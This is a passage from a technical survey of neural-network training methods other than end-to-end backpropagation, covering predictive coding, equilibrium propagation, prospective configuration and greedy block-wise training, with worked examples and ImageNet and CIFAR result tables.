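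$$\Delta W_\ell = \eta\,\big(\varepsilon_\ell\odot\phi'(a_\ell)\big)\,h_{\ell-1}^{\top}.$$

Both updates use only quantities from a layer and its neighbours. At the balance point, the errors follow the same recursion as in backpropagation, except that the recursion uses the settled activities instead of those from the forward pass.

The recursion still contains the transposed weights, so the weight transport problem remains. Song and colleagues point out that the forward and feedback weights receive equal changes, so a little weight decay makes them symmetric, as in the Kolen–Pollack rule.

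### Turning a nudge into a gradient

Equilibrium propagation adds a small multiple of a cost $C$, such as the squared output error, to the energy:

$$F = E + \beta C.$$

The number $\beta$ is the nudging strength. Let $h^\beta$ be the state in which the network settles, so that $h^0$ is the ordinary forward pass. The gradient of the cost for any weights $\theta$ is then

$$\nabla_\theta C = \frac{d}{d\beta}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\bigg|_{\beta=0} \approx \frac1\beta\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}(h^\beta) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}(h^0)\right].$$

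This follows from treating the settled energy as a function of $\theta$ and $\beta$ alone. Because the activities are at a stationary point, small shifts in them do not change the energy to first order. Its derivative is therefore $C$ with respect to $\beta$ and $\partial F/\partial\theta$ with respect to $\theta$. Differentiating in either order gives the same result, so the rate at which $\partial F/\partial\theta$ changes with $\beta$ equals the gradient of $C$. In a predictive coding network, the term for $h^0$ is zero because all the errors are zero.

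Take a network with $h_1 = w_1x$ and output $w_2h_1$, where $x = 1$, $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and the target is 1. The output is 2 and the error is 1, so the true gradient for $w_1$ is $1 \times 2 = 2$. With a nudge of strength $\beta$ and half the squared error as the cost, the output $o$ and the hidden activity settle where

$$h_1 - 1 = 2\,(o - 2h_1), \qquad o - 2h_1 = -\beta\,(o-1).$$

The solution is $h_1 = 1 - 2\beta/(1+5\beta)$. The estimated gradient is the drop in $h_1$ divided by $\beta$, or $2/(1+5\beta)$. The centred version settles twice, once with $\beta$ and once with $-\beta$, and averages the two estimates, which gives $2/(1-25\beta^2)$.

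| Nudging strength $\beta$ | One nudge | Centred | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.905 | 2.005 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.333 | 2.667 | 2 |

At $\beta = 0.01$, centring reduces the error from 4.8% to 0.25%. At $\beta = 0.1$, both estimates are off by a third, in opposite directions. As $\beta$ approaches 0.2, the centred estimate grows without limit, because the energy with the negative nudge loses its minimum. Centring therefore helps only if the nudge is small, but if it is too small, its effect is lost in rounding error.

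Settling once per example, with the sign of the nudge picked at random, takes about half the computation of the centred estimate. The estimates are noisier, but their average over many examples equals the centred estimate. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, each estimate is either 1.33 or 4.

### Clamping and layer targets

The older way to train a predictive coding network is to clamp the output, fixing it at the target. In the example, $h_1$ then settles at 0.6. The update signals for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 0.4 and 0.12, while the true gradients are 2 and 1, so the update differs from the gradient in direction as well as size.

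Target propagation takes this idea further by calculating what each layer's activity should have been. Difference target propagation, from 2015, trains a network $g$ at each layer to invert the layer above, and sets the target

$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + g(\hat h_{\ell+1}) - g(h_{\ell+1}).$$

Subtracting the last term cancels much of the error from an imperfect inverse. In the example, a perfect inverse halves its input, so the target for $h_1$ is $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$, the value that would have made the output correct. The clamped network's 0.6 lies between this target and the forward value of 1. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) shows that settled activities interpolate between the two more generally.

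### Full-size ImageNet

Until 2026, predictive coding had reached only Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes of small images, and equilibrium propagation only a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. In June, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined the two methods to train a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet:

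| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% | 36 hours |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 33.81% | 13.23% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, random sign | 34.73% | 14.02% | 10 days |

Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is missing from the network's five best guesses. The gap of 1.5 points in top-1 error is much smaller than the seven to eight points that separated Lin and colleagues' nonlinear direct feedback from backpropagation on ImageNet, although the architectures differ. Adding skip connections gave nearly the same results. The network is old-fashioned, and Kerjan and colleagues expect deeper residual networks to perform better but take much longer to settle.

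In a five-layer network on four smaller datasets, equilibrium propagation and backpropagation had error rates within half a percentage point of each other. Switching the training objective from squared error to cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, had a much larger effect, lowering top-1 error on the shrunken ImageNet by about 11 points with either method. Results barely changed as the nudging strength varied from 0.0002 to 0.1, provided that the network had at least four rounds of settling.

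Nudging and clamping did about equally well on CIFAR-100. On the shrunken ImageNet, nudging with cross-entropy clearly outperformed both clamping and nudging with squared error, except when all the nudges were positive. Nudging works with any differentiable loss function, while clamping does not define one explicitly. Much of nudging's advantage on harder tasks may therefore come from using cross-entropy.

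The centred version took 12 times as long as backpropagation because every batch needs two rounds of settling, each with ten passes through the layers. Kerjan and colleagues think that better-compiled code could narrow this gap. Analogue hardware could in principle do the settling physically, but they say it is unclear whether a device could efficiently implement this energy and its nudged dynamics. One reason for doubt is that the total energy often rose during nudging in their simulations. The final state was therefore not generally the energy's lowest point, and a device that can only lower its energy might settle somewhere else. Still, the result suggests that when equilibrium propagation fails to scale in other physical systems, the problem may lie more in those systems than in the learning method.

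Hopfield networks are closer to such systems, because activity flows in both directions even when the network is making a prediction. E P and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, trained a 13-layer residual Hopfield network to 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for a similar feedforward network trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-100 it was four points behind, at 71.1%. Its weights were smaller and less spread out than the feedforward network's, especially in the deeper layers. The learning rule may have found a different kind of solution, or the difference may come from the feedforward network's batch normalisation, which makes the overall scale of a layer's weights nearly irrelevant.

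In *PotentialEP*, Gower (2026) trained a predictive coding network with equilibrium propagation to generate CIFAR-10 images. The updates had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with backpropagation's. The generator had an FID of 3.64, compared with 3.54 for backpropagation. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. With updates this similar, there is little reason to expect the two methods to learn different features.

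### Why errors fade with depth

Settling gets harder as networks get deeper. After the forward pass all the prediction errors are zero, and the target creates one only at the output. Each layer responds only to its neighbours, so the error moves back one layer per settling step if all the layers update together. Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, prove that the error's length when it first reaches layer $\ell$ is at most proportional to $\gamma^{L-\ell}$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an error that has travelled ten layers arrives about $10^{10}$ times smaller. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding such a small change to an activity near 1 has no effect.

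Further settling can rebuild the signal if rounding has not reduced it to zero, but that may take many steps. Kerjan and colleagues avoided the shrinkage by using a step size of 1. They also updated the even and odd layers in turn, which moves the error two layers per round. Casnici and colleagues send the output error directly to every layer through learned feedback weights. They use it for a preliminary weight update that creates a prediction error in every layer at once. With this method, one settling step was enough to match or beat standard predictive coding, and training time fell by more than 60% in networks of seven and nine layers.

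*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) identifies two further problems. As a network grows, especially in depth, the energy becomes very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A step small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress along the flat ones. The forward pass of a standard predictive coding network also tends to vanish or explode with depth, which gives settling a bad starting point.

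*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) keeps activities at a stable size by adding fixed scaling factors to the energy, chosen according to the network's width and depth. With these factors, residual networks of up to 128 layers trained stably and performed competitively on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. These are easy tasks, so good accuracy does not prove that the early layers received a useful signal. Seely and Gould found in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) that even with this kind of scaling, the error signal can stay concentrated near the output when settling time is limited. In deep, narrow networks, predictive coding still did much worse than backpropagation.

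### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues argue that the shift in activities is an advantage. They call the principle prospective configuration, because the network first settles into the activities it should have after learning and then changes the weights to produce them. Researchers had long regarded the shift as an unwanted side effect and looked for ways to suppress it so that the updates would match backpropagation.

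In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections from sight to sound. The expectation of smelling salmon depends on some of the same connections, so it would be weaker next time too.

An example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The input and all weights are 1, so both outputs are 1, and the target is $(0, 1)$. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the first output equally, and leaves the weight to the second output unchanged. For a small step, the outputs change in the direction $(-2, -1)$, so the second output, which was already correct, falls half as much as the first.

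If the outputs are instead clamped at $(0, 1)$, the hidden activity settles at $2/3$. The second output has a positive error of $1/3$ because the reduced hidden activity no longer predicts it fully. The weight into that output therefore increases, which offsets most of the unwanted decrease in the output. The outputs change in the direction $(-7, -1)$, so the correct one falls only a seventh as much as the wrong one.

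Song and colleagues measure this with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the output and the direction from the output to the target. Here it is 0.89 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding.

They then compared the two rules under conditions that animals face: learning from one example at a time, learning from few examples, alternating between tasks, and adapting to change. In the task-switching experiment, a network switched every four updates between classifying five types of clothing and classifying five other types, for 84 updates in total. Both tasks used the same five output units. Predictive coding forgot less and relearned faster. Its advantage was especially large when the meanings of five of the ten outputs changed every 64 epochs. It also reduced the test error faster in a 15-layer network trained on only 60 images per class, and did better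 in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

Song and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, so poorly chosen learning rates are unlikely to explain the difference. But most of the networks had only 32 units per hidden layer, because larger ones did well on the clothing images under either rule. Song and colleagues also compared the rules by number of weight updates rather than by computation, and each predictive coding update typically took about 60 settling steps.

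### Sample efficiency

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, explain the reduced interference mathematically for linear networks. Let $M_\ell$ be the product of all the weight matrices above layer $\ell$, with $M_L = I$, and let $r$ be the target minus the output. Write $h_\ell$ for the forward activities and $h_\ell^*$ for the settled ones. For one example, the output changes at the rates

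$$\text{backpropagation: } \sum_\ell \lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2\, M_\ell M_\ell^{\top}\, r, \qquad \text{predictive coding: } \sum_\ell (h_{\ell-1}^{*}\cdot h_{\ell-1})\, M_\ell M_\ell^{\top}\, S^{-1} r,$$

where $S = \sum_\ell M_\ell M_\ell^{\top}$. Under backpropagation, the matrices $M_\ell M_\ell^{\top}$ turn the change away from $r$. Settling contributes the factor $S^{-1}$. If the numbers $h_{\ell-1}^{*}\cdot h_{\ell-1}$ are the same for every layer, the matrices add up to $S$ and cancel it, and the output moves straight towards the target.

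In the bear network these numbers are 1 and $2/3$, so the cancellation is incomplete. Dividing each layer's learning rate by its number fixes this and gives a change in the direction $(-1, 0)$, exactly towards the target. Oliviers and colleagues prove that this correction always works for single examples in linear networks.

The starting weights affect how nearly equal these numbers are. In linear networks with 512 units per layer, the average target alignment after one update was:

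| Starting weights | Hidden layers | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve activity size | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Preserve activity size | 12 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| PyTorch default | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| PyTorch default | 8 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| PyTorch default | 12 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

With the default weights, activity shrinks so much over 12 layers that some of the numbers change sign, and predictive coding does worse than backpropagation.

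Predictive coding showed a similar advantage in nonlinear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images. Across 18 combinations of dataset, depth and bottleneck width, its reconstruction error was 39% to 71% of backpropagation's. On CIFAR-10, with eight layers and the widest bottleneck, the error was 0.059 for predictive coding and 0.153 for backpropagation. These errors were measured after only 250 or 300 weight updates, so they show faster learning rather than a better final model. Each predictive coding update also took 100 settling steps.

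Natural gradient descent also achieves perfect target alignment, by correcting backpropagation's gradient for the way weights interact. Innocenti similarly shows that predictive coding implicitly uses second-order information, which describes the curvature of the loss. Predictive coding might therefore lose some of its advantage when compared with backpropagation using a second-order optimiser, which would be a fairer comparison than plain gradient descent.

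Oliviers and colleagues predict that predictive coding has its largest advantage in deep, narrow networks, but Seely and Gould found that it did worst there. Incomplete settling probably explains much of the conflict. The theory assumes that activities reach equilibrium, while Seely and Gould allowed only one or two settling steps per layer.

Settling does not guarantee low interference either. In one test from *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026), standard predictive coding had a median interference of 2.01, compared with 1.13 for backpropagation. Making some errors count a thousand times as much as others during settling lowered predictive coding's median to 0.25, but only when the weight updates used the unweighted errors.

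### Matching the gradient or improving on it

The case for equilibrium propagation on ImageNet is that it follows backpropagation's gradient closely. The case for prospective configuration is that it departs from that gradient. Both can be true, because they describe different strengths of nudging. In the bear network, with half the squared error as the cost, the two measures move in opposite directions:

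| Nudging strength $\beta$ | Gradient cosine | Target alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Output clamped | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A weakly nudged network should learn nearly the same features as one trained with backpropagation, and suffer nearly the same interference. Kerjan and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that local settling can produce an accurate gradient at scale, but it provides no evidence that settling leads to better features.

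With strong nudging, what the hidden units learn can differ more from what they learn under backpropagation, except in very wide networks, where predictive coding approaches backpropagation. Song and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people learned to compensate for a push in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. When the "blue" push later came with a red background, people still adjusted their response to blue. Backpropagation can't reproduce this, because the hidden unit for the blue context is silent and a silent unit's outgoing weights have zero gradient. In predictive coding, the push activates that unit during settling, so its weights can change. No one has yet shown that such differences improve generalisation in large networks.

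Seely and Gould make the trade-off adjustable by giving each layer a second variable, which accumulates the layer's prediction error during settling and feeds it back into the activities. In the two-weight network with target 1, ordinary predictive coding leaves $h_1$ at 0.6. With the extra variable, $h_1$ returns to its forward value of 1, and the variable converges to $-2$, the negative of the true gradient. Using two settling steps per layer, the method matched backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST in networks of up to 128 layers, but it did worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

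At equilibrium, this eliminates prospective configuration entirely. Letting the accumulated error leak away restores some of it, and intermediate amounts of leak recovered much of the benefit while keeping most of the agreement with backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes that the strength of feedback onto neurons plays a similar role in the cortex, with learning resembling backpropagation when feedback is weak and relying on targets when it is strong.

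## Training image classifiers one block at a time

Random feedback and predictive coding both try to tell the hidden layers about the error at the output. Supervised greedy training gives up on that. It cuts the network into blocks with stop-gradients, gives each block an auxiliary head, and trains the block to classify the input from its own output. Write $f_j$ for block $j$, $g_j$ for its head and $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient. Then

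$$z_j = f_j(\mathrm{sg}(z_{j-1})), \qquad \mathcal{L}_j = \mathrm{CE}\big(g_j(z_j),\, y\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_j$ changes only $f_j$ and $g_j$. The last block needs no head because the network's own readout follows it. The other heads have no use after training.

Each block is still trained by ordinary backpropagation, so weight transport remains within it, but the block can update without waiting for the blocks above it. The method's success depends on whether later blocks can use what earlier blocks produce. The name "greedy" refers to the risk that they can't, because each block is trained only to lower its own loss.

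### One layer after another

The older, sequential schedule trains the first block to completion, freezes it, and then trains the second on its outputs. The idea dates from the 1960s, but before 2018, networks trained only this way had reached about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than good hand-designed features.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, made it work on a much harder task. Each of their blocks was a single convolutional layer. The simplest head averaged the layer's output over the four quarters of the image and applied a linear classifier. Larger heads put one or two extra convolutional layers in front of the averaging. On ImageNet, with eight blocks unless the network is a standard one, the results were:

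| Network | Training | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight blocks | Layer by layer, linear heads | 58.1% | 79.7% |
| Eight blocks | Layer by layer, one hidden layer in each head | 65.7% | 86.3% |
| Eight blocks | Layer by layer, two hidden layers in each head | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| VGG-11 | Layer by layer, two hidden layers in most heads | 67.6% | 88.0% |
| VGG-11 | Backpropagation | 67.9% | 88.0% |
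| AlexNet | Backpropagation | 56.5% | 79.1% |

AlexNet started the deep-learning boom in computer vision in 2012, and the VGG networks followed in 2014. On ImageNet, feedback alignment reached 6.6% accuracy in a network that reached 50.9% when trained with backpropagation.

The first three rows make a deeper head look somewhat more valuable than it is, because the last head stays in the finished network and adds layers to it, and because the versions with deeper heads also used batch normalisation. The VGG-11 comparison is cleaner because both networks have the same architecture and nearly equal accuracy.

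This works partly because adding a layer need not increase the training loss. ReLU activations are never negative, so a new ReLU layer with identity weights passes them on unchanged, and the previous head would classify just as well on top of it. Training that starts from those weights and keeps its best result therefore can't end with a higher training loss, at least where the new layer doesn't shrink the image. But this doesn't show how much a new layer will help.

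The sequential schedule saves memory. On CIFAR-10, the version with linear heads scored 88.3%, while end-to-end training of the same network scored 89.7% but used five times as much GPU memory. However, each layer still has to wait for the previous one to finish training.

### All the blocks at once

The simultaneous schedule removes that wait. *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) introduced decoupled greedy learning, in which each block processes a batch, passes its output on, and immediately updates from its own head. The next block can start while the previous one is still computing its update.

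A drawback of training the blocks simultaneously is that later blocks learn from inputs that keep changing. Belilovsky and colleagues proved that each block's training still converges if its inputs settle quickly enough that the distance between their current and final distributions, summed over all of training, is finite. The proof applies only to each block's own loss and doesn't guarantee a good final output. In practice, the changing inputs did little harm. In a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, the fourth layer soon caught up with its sequentially trained counterpart, which had received fully trained inputs from the start.

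Parallel training also makes the cost of the heads more important, because a slow head holds up its block. On CIFAR-10 the trade-off looked like this:

| Head | Computation relative to the largest block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 200% | 92.2% |
| Average down in stages, then a small network | 4.0% | 91.2% |
| Average down to 2 × 2, then a small network | 0.7% | 90.6% |

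A head that needs almost no computation therefore loses only about one and a half points. This is an advantage over Jaderberg and colleagues' synthetic gradients, which require an auxiliary network to predict a derivative for every activation. A classifier head predicts only class scores, so it can first average away most of the spatial detail. In a reproduction of their CIFAR-10 experiment, greedy training clearly beat synthetic gradients on training loss and test accuracy.

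With the 4% type of head, the ImageNet top-1 accuracies were:

| Network | Blocks | Decoupled greedy learning | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 10 | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| VGG-13 | 4 | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| VGG-19 | 4 | 69.2% | 69.7% |
| VGG-19 | 2 | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 2 | 74.5% | 74.4% |

With few blocks, greedy training matched backpropagation, but both methods used a shortened training schedule. An earlier paper by the same researchers lists 78.3% for a fully trained ResNet-152, so these results don't show that greedy training would still match backpropagation after longer training.

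A buffer of stored outputs between blocks can further reduce their need to run in step, because a block can reuse old inputs while it waits for new ones. Belilovsky and colleagues slowed one layer of a five-layer network at random. Accuracy held up until that layer ran about 1.2 times slower than the others, and fell only a little beyond that.

Nøkland and Eidnes proposed a closely related method in 2019, in *Training neural networks with local error signals*. They trained every layer with two losses. The first was the usual cross-entropy. The second measured the similarity between each pair of examples, once from the layer's features and once from the labels, and penalised the difference. This second loss is lower when a layer groups examples of the same class, even where a linear classifier can't yet separate them. According to Belilovsky and colleagues, the method could not scale to ImageNet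 at the time.

### A feature that only later layers can use

The drop at ten blocks in VGG-13 may occur because the local loss does not train a block to keep features that later blocks need but its own head cannot use.

Suppose the input has three bits. The first two, $a$ and $b$, are independent coin flips. The label is $y = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The third bit, $c$, agrees with $y$ 80% of the time. The first block is one linear unit, and its head is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy.

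The unit could carry the sum $a + b$. When $y = 1$ the sum is always 1, and when $y = 0$ it is 0 or 2 equally often. Its average is 1 in both cases, so it is uncorrelated with the label, and the best linear head gives it a weight of zero. The same is true of any other weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, and adding one to $c$ doesn't help either. The local loss is therefore lowest when the unit carries $c$ alone. Every later block receives only $c$, so adding more blocks cannot raise the accuracy above 80%.

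End-to-end training can reach 100%. If the first unit carries $s = a + b$, a second layer with two ReLU units can compute

$$y = \max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s-1),$$

which is 0, 1 and 0 for $s = 0$, 1 and 2. Gradient descent is not certain to find this solution, since it could also settle on $c$. But the end-to-end loss does reward it.

Mutual information measures how much information one variable gives about another, in bits. Here $a + b$ carries the full 1 bit about the label, and $c$ carries about 0.28. The greedy block discards nearly three quarters of the input's information about the label while minimising its classification loss. The guarantee that a new layer need not make things worse still holds, but here it means only that accuracy need not fall below 80%.

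If the layer has two linear units, one can carry $c$ and the other $a + b$, and later layers can then reach 100% accuracy. The local loss doesn't reward keeping $a + b$, but it doesn't penalise it either, because the head can give the second unit zero weight. A mixture of $a$ and $b$ left over from the random starting weights may be enough for the later layers. If both units are ReLUs, they can compute the two terms in the formula above, and then even a linear head can classify every input correctly. Wide layers should therefore discard information that later layers need less often than narrow layers do.

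A better head also helps. With two hidden ReLU units, the head can compute XOR from $a + b$. The loss would then be zero for the sum, compared with 0.72 bits per example for $c$, so training would favor keeping the sum even in a single-unit block. This probably explains much of why deeper heads did so well in the ImageNet experiments.

### Helping early blocks keep what later ones need

Wang and colleagues introduced InfoPro in *Revisiting locally supervised learning* (2021) to address the loss of information. According to *MAN++* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each block has a classifier head and a second small network that is trained to reconstruct the input image from the block's output. The reconstruction error is part of the local loss, so discarding information about the image increases the loss even if the block doesn't need that information for classification.

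In the XOR example, the reconstruction term helps when the block has two linear units but not when it has one. The three bits are pairwise uncorrelated and have equal variance, so with a linear decoder any single linear unit reconstructs exactly a third of the total variance. The reconstruction term is therefore the same for $c$ and $a + b$, and the classifier still tips the choice towards $c$. With two units, the term pushes the second to carry some mixture of $a$ and $b$, and later layers can recover the label from any mixture that includes both. The term protects information whether or not it is relevant, so it works best when the block has spare capacity.

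Su and colleagues' comparisons were also mixed. InfoPro had a lower error than decoupled greedy learning in all four of their CIFAR-10 settings, but a higher error in all eight settings on STL-10 (also photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (images of house numbers). The two methods also use different heads, so the reconstruction term may not explain all of the difference.

*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Lyu, Wu and Du, 2025) makes nearly the opposite choice. It argues that earlier local losses let through too much irrelevant information, and adds a penalty on the entropy of each layer's output. It reports accuracy comparable to end-to-end training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In the XOR example, such a penalty would make matters worse, because $a + b$ has 1.5 bits of entropy and $c$ has only 1. So whether a block should keep or discard more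 information seems to depend on whether its head can separate useful information from irrelevant information.

AugLocal (2024) changes the head instead. It builds each head to resemble some of the network's later layers, so that a block learns features suited to the processing that follows. Su and colleagues say that it performs better than InfoPro and decoupled greedy learning when there are many blocks, but that its heavy heads slow training and cancel much of the memory saving.

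In their own method, MAN++, each block's head contains a copy of the next block's first layer, including its weights as well as its structure. A slow moving average moves the copy's weights towards those of the original, and a learned bias compensates for differences between the two blocks' features. No derivative passes between blocks, but the head's error travels back through an approximate copy of the next block's weights. MAN++ is therefore less local than the other methods, and information about the final loss can pass back from block to block through the weights.

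For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the test errors were:

| Method | 32 blocks | 55 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled greedy learning | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| InfoPro | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| InfoPro with MAN++ | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Backpropagation (no blocks) | 5.4% | 5.4% |

MAN++ removes more than half of the gap, but its error with 55 blocks is still 1.6 times that of backpropagation. In a smaller network with 16 blocks, the moving average alone lowered the error of decoupled greedy learning from 14.1% to 11.1%, and the bias lowered it to 9.1%. These tests did not include a head of the same size without the moving average, so some of the gain may come from a larger head.

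With two to four blocks on ImageNet there is little or no gap left to close. The top-1 errors were:

| Network | Backpropagation | InfoPro, 2 blocks | InfoPro, 4 blocks | InfoPro with MAN++, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 22.03% | 21.85% | 22.81% | 21.66% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.60% | 21.45% | 22.93% | 21.28% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.64% | 20.35% | 21.69% | 20.16% |

Splitting ResNet-152 into four blocks cut peak memory from 26.3 to 14.0 gigabytes. On one GPU, training ResNet-101 in blocks took about 22% longer than backpropagation because of the heads. With one block on each of four GPUs, it was about 9% faster than ordinary data-parallel backpropagation.

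Su and colleagues also report slightly lower errors than backpropagation for vision transformers, but those results are weaker evidence. The error under backpropagation rose from 35.6% for the smallest transformer to 39.2% for the largest, whereas well-trained transformers normally improve with size. For VGG-13 with ten blocks, they report errors of 35.6% for decoupled greedy learning and 28.4% for backpropagation. The first figure is identical to the one from Belilovsky and colleagues' shortened schedule, under which backpropagation had an error of 33.4%, so much of the seven-point gap probably comes from the training schedule. MAN++ reached 30.9%, 2.5 points behind backpropagation's 28.4%.

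### How classes become separable with depth

A linear head trains every layer to make the classes as linearly separable as possible right away. Alain and Bengio's probes showed that this separability is only a by-product of training with backpropagation.

Belilovsky and colleagues tested the effect of making linear separability an explicit training goal. They trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with heads of different depths, then fitted a new linear classifier to each layer. With linear heads, accuracy rose fastest over the first few layers but levelled off early. With hidden layers in the heads, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended higher, and deeper heads strengthened this pattern. Training every layer for linear separability therefore left the last layer less linearly separable than training with deeper heads did.

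They also fitted small convolutional networks to each layer to measure how useful its features were for further nonlinear processing. These scores improved with depth for all the networks, but much more when the heads had hidden layers. The XOR example shows how the two measures can differ, since a probe rates $a + b$ as useless although a network with one hidden layer can compute the label from it perfectly.

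End-to-end training seems to be the extreme case, in which everything above a layer serves as its head. If so, separability should rise slowly in the early layers and steeply in the later ones. The probe errors for Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 fit this pattern, but they come from a different network and dataset.

Su and colleagues also used CKA to compare the features of locally trained networks with those of networks trained by backpropagation. InfoPro's early layers scored below 0.60. MAN++ raised the average across layers to 0.74 in a 32-layer network and 0.70 in a 110-layer one.

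Lyu and colleagues argue that backpropagation resembles greedy training because it implicitly trains a network layer by layer. They tracked VGG-16 and ResNet-18 over 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and estimated how much information each layer shared with the layers of the finished network. The shallow layers approached their final state quickly and the deep ones much later. But this order doesn't show that the early layers learn the same features they would have learned if trained alone, since small late changes influenced by the layers above could still matter a great deal.

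### Backward feature correction

In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that deep learning works because training higher layers together with lower ones corrects the lower layers' features. In their account, a layer trained without the layers above it is trained to fit parts of the target that are too complex for it, which distorts its features. Once higher layers fit those parts, further training can remove the distortion from the lower layer.

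A shortened version of one of their examples has the target

$$x_1^4 + \alpha\,(x_1^4 + x_3)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is small. The network first squares its inputs. A lower layer then squares weighted sums of those squares, so it can produce terms of degree four. An upper layer squares weighted sums of what the lower layer and the inputs provide. Ideally the lower layer would learn $x_1^4$ and the upper layer would use it to build the second term.

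Trained on its own, the lower layer also fits what it can of the second term. For some input distributions it ends up with roughly $(x_1^2 + \alpha x_3^2)^2$, so its feature is wrong by an amount of order $\alpha$. Freezing the layer at this point makes the error permanent. If both layers keep training, the upper layer builds its term from the slightly wrong feature. That term already carries a factor of $\alpha$, so its error is only of order $\alpha^2$. The unexplained part of the target shrinks accordingly, and the lower layer moves to about $(x_1^2 + \alpha^2 x_3^2)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the unwanted coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The better feature then improves the upper layer again, and repeating this cycle makes the error arbitrarily small.

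Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for a particular class of targets. Each target is itself a network with quadratic activations and skip connections, and its output is a weighted sum over layers:

$$G^\star(x) = \sum_{\ell=2}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, \mathrm{Sum}\big(G^\star_\ell(x)\big), \qquad \alpha_{\ell+1} \ll \alpha_\ell.$$

Layer $\ell$ computes polynomials of degree $2^\ell$. The information gap condition on the weights $\alpha_\ell$ means that each layer contributes much less to the output than the one before. The proof also assumes layers that narrow quickly with depth, well-behaved weight matrices, and inputs that follow a Gaussian or certain mixtures of Gaussians.

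For such targets, a variant of stochastic gradient descent reaches any desired error $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples and steps that is polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The algorithm adds layers from the bottom up, as sequential training does, but it keeps training the lower ones. When the first $\ell$ layers have reached an error of $\varepsilon$, the squared error in the features of a lower layer $\ell'$ is at most of order

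$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2 + \varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2}.$$

Each added layer replaces $\alpha_{\ell+1}$ with a smaller number, so training higher layers improves the features of lower ones.

They also prove that kernel methods, linear regression on fixed features, and networks with a single hidden layer need about $d^{2^L}$ samples or steps to learn these targets (up to a constant factor in the exponent), which is more than any polynomial in $d$ once $L$ grows. The theorem requires $L$ to grow more slowly than $\log\log d$. For a million inputs, $\log_2\log_2 d$ is only about 4.3, so the theorem describes a mathematical limit rather than anything like a 110-layer network.

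The experiments are closer to practice. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the first few layers of a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with an ordinary linear readout, froze them, and trained the rest. In effect, this is sequential greedy training with two blocks and a linear head. They then repeated it with the last eight of the early layers left free to change:

| Layers trained first | Accuracy of these layers alone | Freeze them, train the rest | Freeze all but the last eight | Train all layers together |
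|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.1% | 72.9% | – | 79.9% |
| 9 | 67.3% | 69.8% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| 15 | 74.8% | 74.2% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| 21 | 76.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

After 15 frozen layers, the rest of the network added nothing. Letting eight layers adapt recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests the correction has to reach at least eight layers down.

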